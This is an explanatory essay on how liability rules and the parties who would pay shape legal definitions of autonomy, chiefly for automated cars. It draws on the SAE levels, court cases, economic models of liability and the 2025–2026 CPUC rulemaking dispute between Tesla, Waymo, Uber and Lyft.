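# Liability and the Legal Definition of Autonomy: How Those Who Would Pay Influence Where the Line Is Drawn

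## What an autonomy line is and who pays on each side of it

When a machine that can act by itself injures someone or loses someone's money, courts and insurers have to decide whether a person was in charge of it. Many laws and insurance contracts contain a test for this. The test, or autonomy line, classifies a system, or a moment of its use, as "a human is responsible" or "the machine is acting", and different people pay on each side. Road traffic law has some of the most developed examples. Similar tests appear in the rules for medical software and in disputes over AI agents, which are programs that buy, book or negotiate on somebody's behalf.

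Suppose a car's software is steering and controlling the speed on a main road while the woman in the driving seat reads a message on her phone. A man crosses on foot, the software does not brake in time, and the car breaks his leg.

If the law classes the car as driver assistance, meaning the car steers and controls its speed while a human must watch the road throughout, then she was the driver and was not watching. The man sues her for carelessness, and her motor insurer pays. Prosecutors may also charge her. The manufacturer will probably pay nothing unless somebody proves the car was defective.

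If the law classes the same car as self-driving, she was free to look away, and there is no careless driver to sue. In the United States, the man's best claim is then likely to be against the company that made the car or its software, and he has to prove a defect. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, her insurer pays him without proof that anyone was at fault. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, in *Automated Vehicles* (2022), also recommended that a person in her position be immune from prosecution for the way the car drove.

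A manufacturer can end up paying on the driver-assistance side too. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot through Key Largo, Florida. He bent down to look for a dropped phone, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend. A jury ordered Tesla to pay $243 million, and in February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict (Insurance Journal, 2026). The jury put 33% of the fault on Tesla (快科技, 2026, *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡*). The award includes about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant beyond compensating for the victim's loss. Florida's attorney general has since asked a federal appeals court to erase the judgment or cut the punitive part (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

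### The parties and their legal tools

These disputes involve five kinds of party. The victim suffers the harm. The user sits at the controls or gives the instructions. The deployer is the firm or person that puts the system to use, such as a robotaxi company or a hospital. The developer builds the system. For cars this is usually the manufacturer, although a carmaker may buy its driving software from another firm. The insurer has promised to cover someone's losses. The owner of a private car is often both user and deployer, while for liability purposes a robotaxi passenger is neither.

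After an ordinary road accident, the usual claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. The claimant has to prove that the defendant owed the victim a duty of care, breached it, and thereby caused damages, according to *Self-Driving Vehicles*, an advisory by the US law firm Greenberg Traurig. Under strict liability, the claimant still has to connect the harm to the defendant or the defendant's product but does not have to prove a lack of care, so a defendant who took every precaution may still have to pay.

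Product liability law covers harm from defective goods, and it can be strict or based on negligence, depending on the jurisdiction and the type of defect. American claimants rely on three types of defect: a design defect, such as an algorithm that fails to predict what pedestrians do; a manufacturing defect, such as a faulty sensor; and a failure to warn, for instance about the conditions in which the system does not work. Ng (2024) argues in *Back in the Driver's Seat* that most state product liability laws put a much heavier burden on people hurt by automated vehicles than on people hurt by ordinary ones. If so, a victim who can no longer sue a careless driver has a defendant with more money but a case that is harder to prove.

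Insurance affects who finally bears the cost of these claims. Many countries make motor insurance compulsory so that a victim can collect even from a driver with no savings, but the cover may be small. China's compulsory policy pays at most 200,000 yuan per accident and nothing to people inside the insured car, according to *自动驾驶出事，找谁赔* (王, 2026) in the magazine *Caijing*; owners buy further third-party cover. An insurer that has paid a victim can usually claim the money back from whoever was at fault, a right called subrogation. Firms can also shift losses among themselves with an indemnity, a contract in which one firm promises to cover another's losses. A carmaker might, for example, require its software supplier to reimburse it for any judgment over the software. This promise does not bind the victim, who can still sue whichever firm the law makes liable.

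央广网's *智能驾驶发生交通事故谁来赔* (2026), a report on the website of China National Radio, describes a hypothetical crash, analyzed by judges of the Beijing Financial Court, in which several of these tools operate together. Liu owns a car with conditional automation, which drives and monitors the road but needs a human to take over when asked. He has compulsory insurance and third-party cover of up to 2 million yuan. He lends the car to Zhou, and while the system is active the car seriously injures a pedestrian. The carmaker produces logs of a transition demand (the signal telling the human to take over within a set time) that Zhou did not respond to. Zhou replies that the system was defective and left him too little time. The pedestrian sues Zhou, Liu, the carmaker and the insurer.

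Under the judges' analysis, the compulsory insurer pays first, the third-party insurer pays next, and the vehicle's side covers any shortfall. The carmaker does not have to pay the pedestrian in advance, even though regulators in the example have opened a defect investigation and ordered a recall. Once the insurer has paid, it may seek recovery from the carmaker. Zhou and the carmaker bear shares in proportion to fault, Zhou for missing the transition demand and the carmaker for the defect. Liu did nothing wrong by lending the car and owes nothing. The party that pays the victim can therefore differ from the party that finally bears the loss, and an autonomy line may matter much more to the party that bears the loss.

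In criminal guiding cases of February 2026, China's top court confirmed that drivers remain fully responsible for safe driving after they switch on assisted driving, according to Xinhua's *China's top court clarifies driver liability in cases involving assisted driving tech* (2026). On compensation, however, 王 reports a September opinion from the same court under which a victim may claim from both the driver and the manufacturer if a defect in a driver-assistance car and the driver's own fault combined to cause the harm. A draft revision of the road traffic law would make manufacturers and importers responsible for traffic violations committed while automated driving is active, but it would not make them bear all the civil or criminal liability.

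### The SAE levels

Most discussions of automated cars use the terms of a six-level scale from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE, an industry body of engineers, first published the scale in 2014. The levels differ mainly in who watches the road and responds to it, and in who acts as the fallback when the system fails or reaches the limits of its design.

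| Level | SAE's name | Who watches the road | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Driver | Driver |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Driver | Driver |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | System | A human, when the system asks |
| 4 | High driving automation | System | System |
| 5 | Full driving automation | System | System |

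At Level 1 the system either steers or controls the speed, and at Level 2 it does both. SAE calls only Level 1 "driver assistance", but in legal argument the phrase usually covers Level 2 as well, and the important disputes are about Level 2. Levels 3 and 4 work only within set conditions, such as certain roads, speeds or weather. At Level 4 (high automation), the system can also reach a safe state without human help, for example by pulling onto the shoulder. A Level 5 system would have to drive anywhere a typically skilled human could.

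SAE describes its levels as "technical rather than legal". The document that defines them is voluntary and imposes no requirements. The manufacturer assigns a level based on the role the design gives the human, not on what the human does. A driver who stops watching the road at Level 1 is therefore still the driver, and a person who wrongly falls asleep at Level 3 is still the fallback.

SAE took most of the scale from a 2013 publication by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute about the legal consequences of vehicle automation, and added Level 5. Minond (2023), in *Liability Issues with Autonomous Vehicles*, writes that the levels directly affect who is responsible for an accident, and cites a Nevada statute that defines a "fully autonomous vehicle" by reference to Levels 4 and 5. The levels have that effect when a legislature, a court or the parties to a contract adopt them. The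 British commissioners instead recommended a test for self-driving that they did not tie to any SAE level.

### Three meanings of autonomy

People use "autonomy" for three different things, and the outcome of a claim can depend on which of them a statute or policy means.

One sense is capability, or what a system can do. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission use "automated vehicle" in this sense, for any vehicle able to drive itself in at least some circumstances, even when the system is off and a human is driving.

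Permission is separate from capability and depends on regulators, contracts and the maker's instructions. In December 2021 the German authority gave Mercedes the first approval under United Nations rules for a system that steers and controls speed within a motorway lane. Under the commissioners' scheme, Britain would also have required a second decision, authorisation, before anyone could lawfully use such a feature as self-driving. Capability and permission also differ in road testing. SAE International gives the example of a prototype intended for Level 4, which remains a Level 4 system even though a test driver has to supervise it on the road.

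Another question of fact is what the system was doing in the few seconds when the harm occurred. One car may offer cruise control at Level 1, highway assistance at Level 2, a traffic-jam feature at Level 3 and automated valet parking at Level 4, and its level at any moment depends on which feature is on. After a Tesla Model 3 crashed into a family's home in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, US crash investigators found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down, which "overrode" Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. 央广网 says the parties to such disputes are most likely to argue over whether automated driving was on at all.

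SAE International and the British commissioners both avoid "autonomous" in their definitions. SAE objects that the word implies self-government, while even the most advanced driving systems run on algorithms and obey their users' commands. The commissioners add that a vehicle with nobody in the driving seat may still rely on staff in a remote operations centre. The word remains in American law. Since July 2026, California police have been able to issue manufacturers a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" when a car breaks a traffic rule while driving itself.

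### The claim in four premises

The claim that liability influences where autonomy lines fall, to the detriment of safety, rests on four premises:

1. The category into which a system falls decides who pays for the harm it causes.
2. The parties know this and can influence the category.
3. They push the category towards the side on which they pay less.
4. The category that results departs from the one that safety would call for.

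Statutes, judgments and policy wordings show who pays. Consultation responses, lobbying records and product decisions can show what a party asked for and what it stood to gain, but they seldom reveal its motive. A request that saves a company money may also have a sound safety reason.

The last premise needs a standard of safety that does not depend on who pays. The Law Commission and the Scottish Law Commission offer one for cars, under which a car counts as self-driving only if it is safe when nobody is watching the road, the vehicle or the way it drives. Research on human attention shows that people find it harder to monitor a task passively than to carry it out, and that once their eyes and minds have wandered, they have little ability to respond to an imminent collision.

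## Why a line that decides who pays gives each party a reason to move it

A party might want an autonomy line in a particular place because the line affects how much it pays. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a driving feature causes an average of $300 of harm per car per year. If the law classes the feature as driver assistance, its maker pays for 10% of the harm, or $30, because a few claimants prove a defect. The driver and her motor insurer pay the other $270. If the law classes the feature as self-driving, the maker pays the full $300.

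A better sensor would cost the maker $100 per car per year and halve the harm. It is worth having overall because it prevents $150 of harm. But the maker would fit it only above the line, where it saves the maker $150 in liability, because below the line it saves only $15.

| | Maker pays | Driver and insurer pay | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below the line, no sensor | $30 | $270 | $300 |
| Below the line, with sensor | $115 | $135 | $250 |
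| Above the line, no sensor | $300 | $0 | $300 |
| Above the line, with sensor | $250 | $0 | $250 |

The maker picks the cheaper option on each side, so its cost is $30 below the line and $250 above it. The $220 difference is its liability step, the increase in a party's expected costs when a system crosses the line. Unless buyers will pay at least $220 a year more for the higher category, the maker makes more money below the line, and the car causes $300 of harm a year instead of $150.

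Other parties also gain or lose when the car crosses the line. The driver and her insurer together save $270, though the insurer's gain may be brief, since competition would push premiums down as claims fell. A pedestrian may gain or lose, because above the line he faces a richer defendant but may have a harder case to prove.

The example assumes the harm is $300 on both sides, which may not be true of a real car. A driver who has to watch the road will catch more of the software's mistakes than one who is allowed to look away. A maker that keeps its car in the lower category may be making a sound safety decision as well as a cheap one. Still, the cost matters to manufacturers. Marchant and Bazzi (2020), in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, call manufacturers' concern about liability one of the greatest roadblocks to faster deployment of autonomous vehicles, and conclude that the concern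 is justified.

### When the line would not matter

An argument in economics implies that where the line is drawn could make no difference to safety. Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, considered a rancher whose cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land and destroy the crops. If the rancher is liable, he will keep fewer cattle whenever the extra animals destroy more than they earn. If he is not liable, and bargaining costs nothing, the farmer will pay him to do so in the same cases, so the herd ends up the same size under either rule (Econlib, *Ronald H. Coase*).

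The same reasoning applies to the car. Suppose the driver's premium exactly reflects the risk of her particular model, and she checks it before she buys. Below the line, a feature that adds $270 a year to her premium makes the car worth $270 a year less to her, and the maker has to lower its price to match. The maker also pays $30 in claims, so it bears the whole $300. Above the line, it pays $300 in claims and does not have to lower the price. The $100 sensor is now worth fitting on either side, because even below the line it cuts the maker's claims by $15 and lets the maker raise the price by $135.

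Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, describe a similar "irrelevance result" in standard models of product liability, where firms sell the efficient quantity whoever is liable, provided that consumers perceive the risk correctly. Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020), in *Smart Products*, note that in their model, if buyers bore all the harm that the maker did not, a price change would exactly offset any shift of liability between maker and buyers.

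In practice, premiums may be much coarser than this, set by the driver's age, her address and a broad class of car. The sensor then hardly changes her premium, so she has little reason to pay extra for it, and the maker would again be spending $100 to save $15. The maker will fit the sensor below the line only if the insurer passes on at least $85 of the $135 fall in its expected claims. If premiums reflected 80% of each model's risk, the maker would fit the sensor but would still save $27 a year by staying below the line.

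Insurance weakens the signal in another way. As Dawid and Muehlheusser point out, a consumer with a deductible pays for each extra dollar of harm only up to the deductible. A large claim may raise her premium later, but by less than the harm.

Some drivers have no insurance and few assets. Dawid and Muehlheusser cite an estimate that 13% of US motorists were uninsured in 2015. If such a driver breaks a pedestrian's leg and cannot pay, the pedestrian bears the loss, which reduces neither the driver's savings nor the price she will pay for the car. Hay and Spier (2003), in *Manufacturer Liability for Harms Caused by Consumers to Others*, find that making only consumers liable works well when they can pay for all the harm they cause. When they cannot, products have too few safety features and people use them too much. If all consumers are alike in this respect, the best rule in the model makes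 the consumer pay first and the manufacturer cover the shortfall.

A pedestrian cannot negotiate with every carmaker whose vehicle might hit him, so nobody represents him at the point of sale. Buyers do negotiate, at least by choosing between cars, but they may misjudge their own attention. Obidzinski and Oytana (2024), in *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, distinguish "sophisticated" users, who know that their attention will lapse, from "naive" users, who do not. A naive user thinks she will always step in correctly when needed, so she will not pay to reduce harm that she does not expect to cause. In the model in *Product safety, contracts, and liability*, contracts can also lead to too little investment in safety, because a firm in some markets uses its contract to disclaim liability.

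### Three ways to act on the incentive

A party that would gain from a different line can try to change the wording of the rule. Suppose a draft law covers any car that "drives itself", and a manufacturer asks the legislature to add "without requiring a human to remain ready to take over". If the legislature agrees, the law would no longer cover cars with conditional automation, which need such a human, even though their hardware and software are unchanged. With the numbers above, a firm with 100,000 such cars on the road would save $22 million a year. Insurers, victims' groups and rival manufacturers can propose other wording. The same thing happens in private when two firms negotiate the definition of "autonomous" in an indemnity or an insurance policy.

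Under self-classification, the maker, not a regulator, decides which category its system falls in, so it may not need to change the rule to change that category. Under SAE's scale, for example, two cars with similar abilities can have different levels if one manufacturer designs its car for a driver who watches the road and the other does not.

Labeling a system as supervised automation may protect its maker less than the maker hopes. Robertson (2024) writes in *Litigating Partial Autonomy* that automakers claim drivers are fully responsible when such systems fail, because the systems require constant human oversight. She argues that this is probably wrong about both what the law is and what it should be, since product liability already offers a way to share responsibility. If courts agree with her, the maker's share below the line will be larger than 10%, and its liability will rise less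 at the line.

A maker can also change the product so that it sits just under the line, by adding a human supervisor. If she prevents a third of the harm, the total falls from $300 to $200, and a rule that rewards the maker for including her has a safety benefit. But her supervision may be only nominal, because she lacks the time, information or attention to prevent the harm. The harm then stays at $300, and most of the bill moves to her or her insurer. Science Focus' *Human drivers should not be responsible for accidents caused by autonomous vehicles* gives a similar warning about cars: companies might avoid responsibility by using systems that fall short of the definition of self-driving, which would mean more hand-offs to drivers and more blame for them.

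In medicine, how much a human contributes can depend on small design choices. According to *Explainability matters* (2025), the liability of the software's designers and manufacturers is narrower when a human user stays in control, and would widen with greater automation without human supervision. But how independent a doctor's judgment is depends on other things, such as whether she sees the software's assessment before or after forming her own and whether she can tell how the software reached it. Two products could therefore give her the same formal authority but very different chances of catching a mistake.

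The supervisor of an AI agent can be in a similar position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person who approves the last step of a task and is exposed to liability, while the designer of the retrieval or memory component that caused the error is not. It draws on a standard principle in the economics of accidents, that a rule tends to lead to too little investment in prevention when a party that could reduce the harm bears none of it.

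### Pulls in the other direction

A manufacturer also has reasons to want the higher category. In the example, the break-even price of $220 a year is about $18 a month, which many buyers might pay to read or answer email on a motorway. Automated features also help sell cars in the lower category. Robertson describes numerous marketing efforts by automakers to gain the public's trust in these features, even as they maintain that the driver must supervise them constantly. A firm may therefore want customers to think of a car as autonomous while courts treat it as driver assistance.

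A deployer may want the higher category even if it brings more liability. A taxi company, for example, saves a driver's wages only if the law lets the car run without a driver. The lower category still requires one, so it would keep the company out of the market it wants to enter.

A manufacturer's liability also depends on the size of the harm. In Stanford CIS's *Who's Responsible When a Self-Driving Car Crashes?*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith suggests that manufacturers may end up with a larger share of a much smaller total liability. In the example, a maker above the line would have to cut the harm by 90%, to $30, to owe no more than it would below the line. A smaller cut could be enough to justify crossing the line if buyers paid more. A carmaker can also use its responsibility as a selling point, and some have pledged to accept liability for crashes that happen while their systems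 are driving.

Regulation sometimes brings legal protection, as it does for some approved medical devices in the United States, so a firm may prefer a regulated category to an unregulated one. For some products, this protection can outweigh the added liability.

### What formal models find

In the formal economic models of liability for autonomous machines described below, the liability rule is set before firms act, so they respond through price, design and investment and never lobby or reclassify anything.

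Obidzinski and Oytana's model comes closest to the choice in the sensor example, because the maker decides how autonomous its product will be. In their numerical illustration, the low-autonomy version needs its user to step in 60% of the time and costs 5 to develop, while the high-autonomy version needs her 20% of the time and costs 25. Harm occurs only when she steps in, and it is worse in the high-autonomy version (30 rather than 20 each time) because she has been paying less attention. High autonomy still leads to less expected harm (6 against 12) and a lower total cost to society.

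If the user bears all the harm, the maker earns 11 from low autonomy and 7 from high autonomy, so it picks low. If the maker bears all the harm in both versions, it loses 1 on low autonomy and earns 1 on high, so it picks high. Liability pushes this maker towards more autonomy, the opposite of what happens in the sensor example, because its share of the harm is the same whichever version it builds. If an autonomy line is drawn between the two versions, so that the maker bears nothing for low autonomy and everything for high, it earns 11 from low and 1 from high. The jump in its share of the harm at the line increases its advantage from choosing the worse product, low autonomy, to 10, compared with 4 when the user bears all the harm.

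These figures assume that the maker sells to everyone, including naive users. Under full liability, the maker could earn slightly more by raising the price and selling only to sophisticated users, which would slow the spread of a product that reduces harm. Obidzinski and Oytana also consider a case in which every user knows her limits and can make an effort to be more attentive. In that case the best rule is no liability for the maker, because the user then has the strongest reason to stay alert and the maker already takes the harm into account through the price. Much of the disagreement over who should pay below the line is about whether drivers fit this description.

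De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues (2021), in *Car accidents in the age of robots*, compare liability rules for roads shared by human-driven and fully autonomous cars, where a driver who buys an autonomous car shifts liability to its manufacturer. They assume that one firm makes autonomous cars, many compete to sell ordinary ones, and buyers get no extra benefit such as free time. Strict liability for both human drivers and the manufacturer leads to more investment and more autonomous cars than a negligence rule. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing, so an autonomous car saves her only the effort of being careful. Under strict liability it also saves her from paying damages, so she will pay more for it. A manufacturer's willingness to have its cars classed as autonomous can therefore depend on how much liability the law places on human drivers.

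Dawid and Muehlheusser study timing by modeling a firm with a monopoly on autonomous cars. The firm decides how much to spend on safety, when to launch and what to charge, while buyers can always choose a conventional car. Many of the model's values come from US data, including an accident rate of 7.4 claims a year per 100 insured cars and an average loss of about $39,000 per damaged vehicle. With these values, the firm never develops the car if it would have to bear more than 29% of the harm. The 29% is an illustration, not an estimate for any real company, because they chose the cost of safety research so that a cut-off would exist.

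Below the cut-off, more liability makes the cars safer in the long run but delays their progress. It raises the price, postpones the launch and reduces early sales, so the firm gains less from early research. For the first eight years the firm with no liability has accumulated the most safety improvements, and the firm that bears 29% takes 20 years to overtake it. Dawid and Muehlheusser conclude that, under strict liability, society would be better off if producers of autonomous cars bore no more liability than producers of conventional cars do now. A negligence rule, under which the firm pays only if its car falls short of a set standard of safety, causes less delay. But the firm in their model cannot sell the same technology as driver assistance, which a real carmaker might do instead of giving up if it found the liability too expensive.

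There is some evidence from real firms for both effects. In a 1988 survey that Dawid and Muehlheusser cite, about a third of firms said the threat of liability had led them to make their products safer, and an equal number said it had led them not to introduce new products.

Shavell (2019), in *On the Redesign of Accident Liability for the World of Autonomous Vehicles*, assumes that every car is fully autonomous, each crash involves two cars whose owners suffer equal losses, manufacturers compete, and buyers know how safe each model is. He finds that making manufacturers strictly liable for the harm their cars cause to others would leave accident risks where they would be with no liability at all. Suppose a crash costs each owner $25,000, or $50,000 in total. Each manufacturer pays for the other owner's loss and recovers the cost from its own customer through a fee for each mile driven. Each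 owner receives compensation for his own loss but pays for the other's through the fee, so a crash still costs him $25,000, the same as if nobody were liable. In one of Shavell's calculations, spending $1,000 more on safety would prevent $1,250 of harm but save the buyer only $625, so he does not spend the money.

Shavell's solution is for manufacturers to pay the damages to the state. An owner then bears his own $25,000 loss as well as the fee for the other owner's loss, so he considers the full $50,000 when he chooses a car and decides how far to travel. In the sensor example, full liability was enough to make the maker fit the sensor, which works if the victims are pedestrians or others who do not own such cars. But when two autonomous cars collide, some of the benefit of a safer car goes to the other car's manufacturer, so a line that makes manufacturers fully liable may improve safety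 less than the example implies.

Guerra and colleagues object that victims would go uncompensated under Shavell's rule and would have little reason to sue. They propose manufacturer residual liability, under which a negligent operator or victim bears the loss and the manufacturer pays whenever neither was negligent, even if the product had no defect. Their model covers only machines over which a human operator has some control, not fully automated ones. In the model, this rule leads operators and victims to take the right amount of care and manufacturers to invest the right amount in safety research. However, people use the machines too much unless manufacturers can charge them by use, for example by the mile.

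This rule does not depend on a product's category, so a manufacturer would gain nothing by relabelling its car, but it would gain by proving that the operator was careless. Guerra and colleagues expect manufacturers to install recording technology in their machines for this purpose, and see this as an advantage because operators who expect such evidence will be more careful. The benefit depends on where courts set the standard of care, which Guerra and colleagues assume is the efficient level. If a court instead expected a driver to watch the road for hours without a lapse while the car did everything else, it would find most drivers negligent, and the manufacturer would pay for very little.

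## Lines drawn by what a vehicle is rated able to do

California defines autonomy by capability. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, "autonomous technology" is technology that can drive a vehicle without a human operator actively controlling or monitoring it. Driver-assistance systems such as adaptive cruise control, lane keeping, automatic emergency braking and traffic-jam assist do not make a car autonomous as long as they cannot, "collectively or singularly", drive it without a human controlling or monitoring it.

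The state Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for autonomous vehicles, uses almost the same wording. Its regulations cover vehicles whose hardware and software can drive "without the active physical control or monitoring of a natural person".

A car therefore has to drive with nobody working the controls and nobody watching the road. If it steers and brakes by itself for an hour but somebody has to watch it, it meets only the first condition. The word "capability" is hard to apply here because some driver-assistance systems can cross a city without the driver touching the wheel, and the software would do much the same if she looked away for part of the trip. Excluding these systems makes sense only if "capable" means able to drive safely enough that nobody needs to watch, and the definition sets no figure for how safe that is.

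Regulators use the SAE levels to decide which vehicles count as autonomous. The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses ride services, explained in a 2025 draft, *Order Instituting Rulemaking to Establish Polices, Processes, and Rules Regarding Autonomous Vehicle*, that the state's DMV treats only vehicles at Level 3 or above as autonomous. A car's SAE level depends on the role its maker designs for the human, so California's test measures rated capability, meaning what the maker commits to the car being able to do unsupervised.

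### How far the maker classifies itself

A manufacturer must apply to the DMV before running autonomous vehicles on California's roads. For uses other than testing, the DMV must approve the application if it finds that the manufacturer has done the testing needed to show the vehicles are safe and has met the DMV's other requirements, according to another California Legislature analysis. The DMV may impose further requirements on vehicles that can operate with no driver inside.

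The DMV therefore examines a maker's claim that its car can drive itself, but the process does not check a claim that it can't. According to the CPUC's draft, Level 2 vehicles neither need an autonomous vehicle permit nor qualify for one. A maker that rates its system at Level 2 files no application, so if the DMV doubted the rating, it would have to raise the question itself. Self-classification matters most for the most capable driver-assistance systems. A California Senate committee paper describes "Level 2+" systems, which combine many assistance features into something close to an autonomous service, and concludes that they do not qualify as autonomous vehicles.

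The same company can be on both sides of the line in different states. In California, Tesla runs a ride service with a person in the driver's seat and rates its Full Self-Driving (Supervised) software at Level 2. In May 2026, Tesla told Texas that it had 42 vehicles operating as robotaxis there, while Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had registered 577 automated vehicles, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla Reveals Its Texas Robotaxi Fleet Is Dwarfed by Waymo’s* (2026).

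### The duties on each side

For a company that carries paying passengers in California, the rating decides which set of rules it has to follow.

| | Ride service using Level 2 cars | Ride service using autonomous vehicles (Level 3 and above) |
|---|---|---|
| DMV permit for the technology | None | Required |
| CPUC permit | Ordinary carrier permit | Carrier permit plus authorization under the autonomous vehicle program |
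| Telling passengers about the technology | No specific rule | Notice and consent plan filed with the CPUC |
| Passenger safety plan | None | Required for driverless service |
| Regular data on trips, incidents and stoppages | None under the autonomous vehicle program | Required |

An earlier CPUC decision requires companies in the full commercial program to report trip locations by zip code and census tract, and to count collisions, citations and any pickup or drop-off more than 18 inches from the curb. In 2024 the CPUC added stoppages, which are stops of two minutes or more in which the vehicle cannot proceed without outside help. In April 2026 the DMV expanded its safety and oversight requirements for all classes of autonomous vehicle, according to Insurance Journal's *California Adopts Rules Allowing Testing And Deployment of Heavy-Duty AVs* (2026).

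When a power failure darkened traffic lights in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, Waymo's cars asked the company's remote staff to confirm that it was safe to cross some intersections. The requests came in faster than the staff could answer them, and some cars waited in the road. Waymo (2026) told the CPUC that 829 of its vehicles operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. and logged 1,593 stoppages, more than 96% of which ended with the car driving on by itself. Waymo cautioned that the total included stops caused by ordinary congestion. Tesla reported that its cars, which had drivers, completed every ride that day without interruption. Waymo chose to disclose its figures after first claiming confidentiality, but it had to collect them because its cars are legally autonomous. Tesla's California service has no such duty.

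Other rules also apply to only one side. Autonomous carriers must ensure that only adults can charter their vehicles. In March 2026 the Service Employees International Union filed a complaint that Waymo had carried unaccompanied minors, and asked for financial penalties and the suspension of Waymo's permit. Waymo replied that the rule stops minors from chartering a car but not from riding in one. The complaint was still open in August, when CPUC's *Assigned Commissioner's Scoping Memo and Ruling* (2026) set its timetable.

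None of these duties determines who pays an injured passenger, but the classification affects that too, because at Level 2 the first claim is against a careless driver or her employer.

### The dispute over supervised rides

On August 28, 2025, the CPUC opened Rulemaking 25-08-013 on autonomous passenger services. According to its announcement (CPUC, 2025), the proceeding also covers driver-assistance systems. In the draft order, the CPUC asked how far carriers should let drivers use Level 2 systems with passengers on board, whether passengers should have to consent, and whether carriers should buy additional insurance.

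Tesla had a direct interest in the answers because it had started its California ride service that July under a charter-party permit, the type that limousine companies hold. In comments filed on October 31, Tesla (2025) reported more than 40,000 completed rides, almost all of which used FSD (Supervised) at some point. It asked the CPUC not to place any restrictions on Level 2 systems in passenger service. Its main argument was that the driver "remains fully responsible for the driving task", so the car is not autonomous.

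Lyft, whose drivers use their own cars, also wanted Level 2 vehicles kept out of the autonomous vehicle programs, arguing that state law does not class them as autonomous. Many ordinary cars now have Level 2 systems, so including them could have brought much of a ride-hailing platform's existing traffic under rules written for robotaxis.

Uber asked the CPUC to distinguish clearly between driver assistance and full autonomy, and to regulate how Level 2 carriers describe their cars so that passengers aren't misled. Uber already offers Waymo's driverless cars on its platform in Austin and Atlanta.

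Waymo asked for the most. It wanted Level 2 carriers to file the same quarterly reports as companies that run autonomous vehicles with a driver on board, and to notify each passenger and get their consent before any trip. The consent form would list what the system can do and warn that the driver must monitor it continuously and be ready to take control. Carriers would submit their plans to CPUC staff for approval. Waymo cited public safety, transparency and rider education. Its proposals would also have imposed on a competitor some of the duties Waymo already has.

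Tesla supported proposals for driver training, safety information for passengers, and advance notice that the driver might use a Level 2 system. It added that a driver should drive manually if a passenger asks at the start of a ride. But it opposed proposals for consent before each use, extra insurance, quarterly reports and a ban on certain product names.

Tesla argued that requiring a passenger's consent would contradict the way a Level 2 system is supposed to work, because under SAE's scale the driver decides when to switch it on. In a February 2026 filing, Tesla (2026) added that consent could be hard to obtain from a passenger who has a disability or does not speak English, and that it could "create confusion as to liability". Tesla did not explain the last point. It may have meant that a defendant would argue that a passenger who had agreed to the system had accepted its risks, or that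 a consent form would make the software look more responsible for the driving than Tesla says it is.

The insurance proposal would have changed costs most directly. Tesla replied that a Level 2 driver has the same responsibility as the driver of an ordinary car, that nobody had presented evidence of added risk, and that higher premiums would raise fares and might put passengers off a safer service. It cited Highway Loss Data Institute studies that linked five technologies to fewer crashes and insurance claims: forward collision warning with automatic braking, emergency braking for pedestrians, lane departure warning, blind spot warning and rear automatic braking. These features warn a human driver or brake in an emergency, and none of them drives the car continuously while a human watches. The studies are good evidence for the features they cover but provide little evidence about FSD (Supervised).

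Tesla reported one crash for every 6.36 million miles driven with its Autopilot technology, which includes FSD (Supervised), compared with one for every 702,000 miles across the United States. Electrek's *Tesla lobbies CA to keep Robotaxi data hidden as Waymo pushes transparency* notes that these figures come from Tesla alone. Electrek's later coverage adds that critics object to comparing mostly highway miles with a national average for all roads, and to counting only crashes that set off airbags or seatbelt pretensioners. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the gap is due to the software.

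**Quarterly reports.** In November, Tesla (2025) argued that Waymo had conceded the key difference, that a Level 2 car still needs a human supervisor. In its view, requiring reports designed for autonomous vehicles would blur two technologies, confuse consumers and produce a lot of data of little value, and might deter carriers from using systems that save lives. Tesla said it knew of no other state with such a rule, and noted that the CPUC could request data about a particular trip and that federal regulators already collect reports of serious Level 2 crashes. Electrek replied that if supervised systems are as safe as Tesla maintains, regular reports would help to prove it. Both arguments have some merit. Federal crash reports do not include the total miles driven, so a regulator cannot calculate a crash rate from them alone. However, a full robotaxi report also covers matters such as wheelchair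 access that have little to do with whether supervision works.

Waymo sought lighter rules for its own class, proposing that companies with at least three years of driverless commercial service report once a year instead of every quarter. It also opposed any standard for how quickly customer support must respond. Tesla and Waymo were closer on consent than their dispute over Level 2 suggests. When the CPUC asked about vehicles built without steering wheels or pedals, Tesla opposed mandatory consent and Waymo opposed adding to the existing notice and consent requirements.

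### "Robotaxi" and "self-driving"

Waymo also asked the CPUC to stop Level 2 carriers from marketing their services as "driverless", "self-driving" or "robotaxi". Tesla used the "Robotaxi" brand for its California service, but told customers there in its app terms that a safety driver using FSD (Supervised) would conduct the ride.

In its February filing, Tesla argued that a ban on the three terms was unnecessary because state law already prohibits false or misleading advertising, including for vehicles, and that a ban would exceed the CPUC's authority over autonomous vehicles. It did not argue that the terms were accurate. This is a narrower case than the one in EVXL's *Tesla’s California “Robotaxi” Is a Limo Service, State Regulator Confirms*, which describes the filing as an argument for the right to keep using all three terms. In a footnote to its argument against the ban, Tesla pointed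 out that California law excludes Level 2 cars from the definition of an autonomous vehicle.

Tesla's position that its cars are not autonomous is legally compatible with its position that the CPUC is the wrong body to police its advertising. But Tesla's preferred outcome would have kept its service outside the duties that apply to autonomous vehicles and left its choice of words to general advertising law. Passengers who relied on the brand name could easily have believed they were buying an autonomous service.

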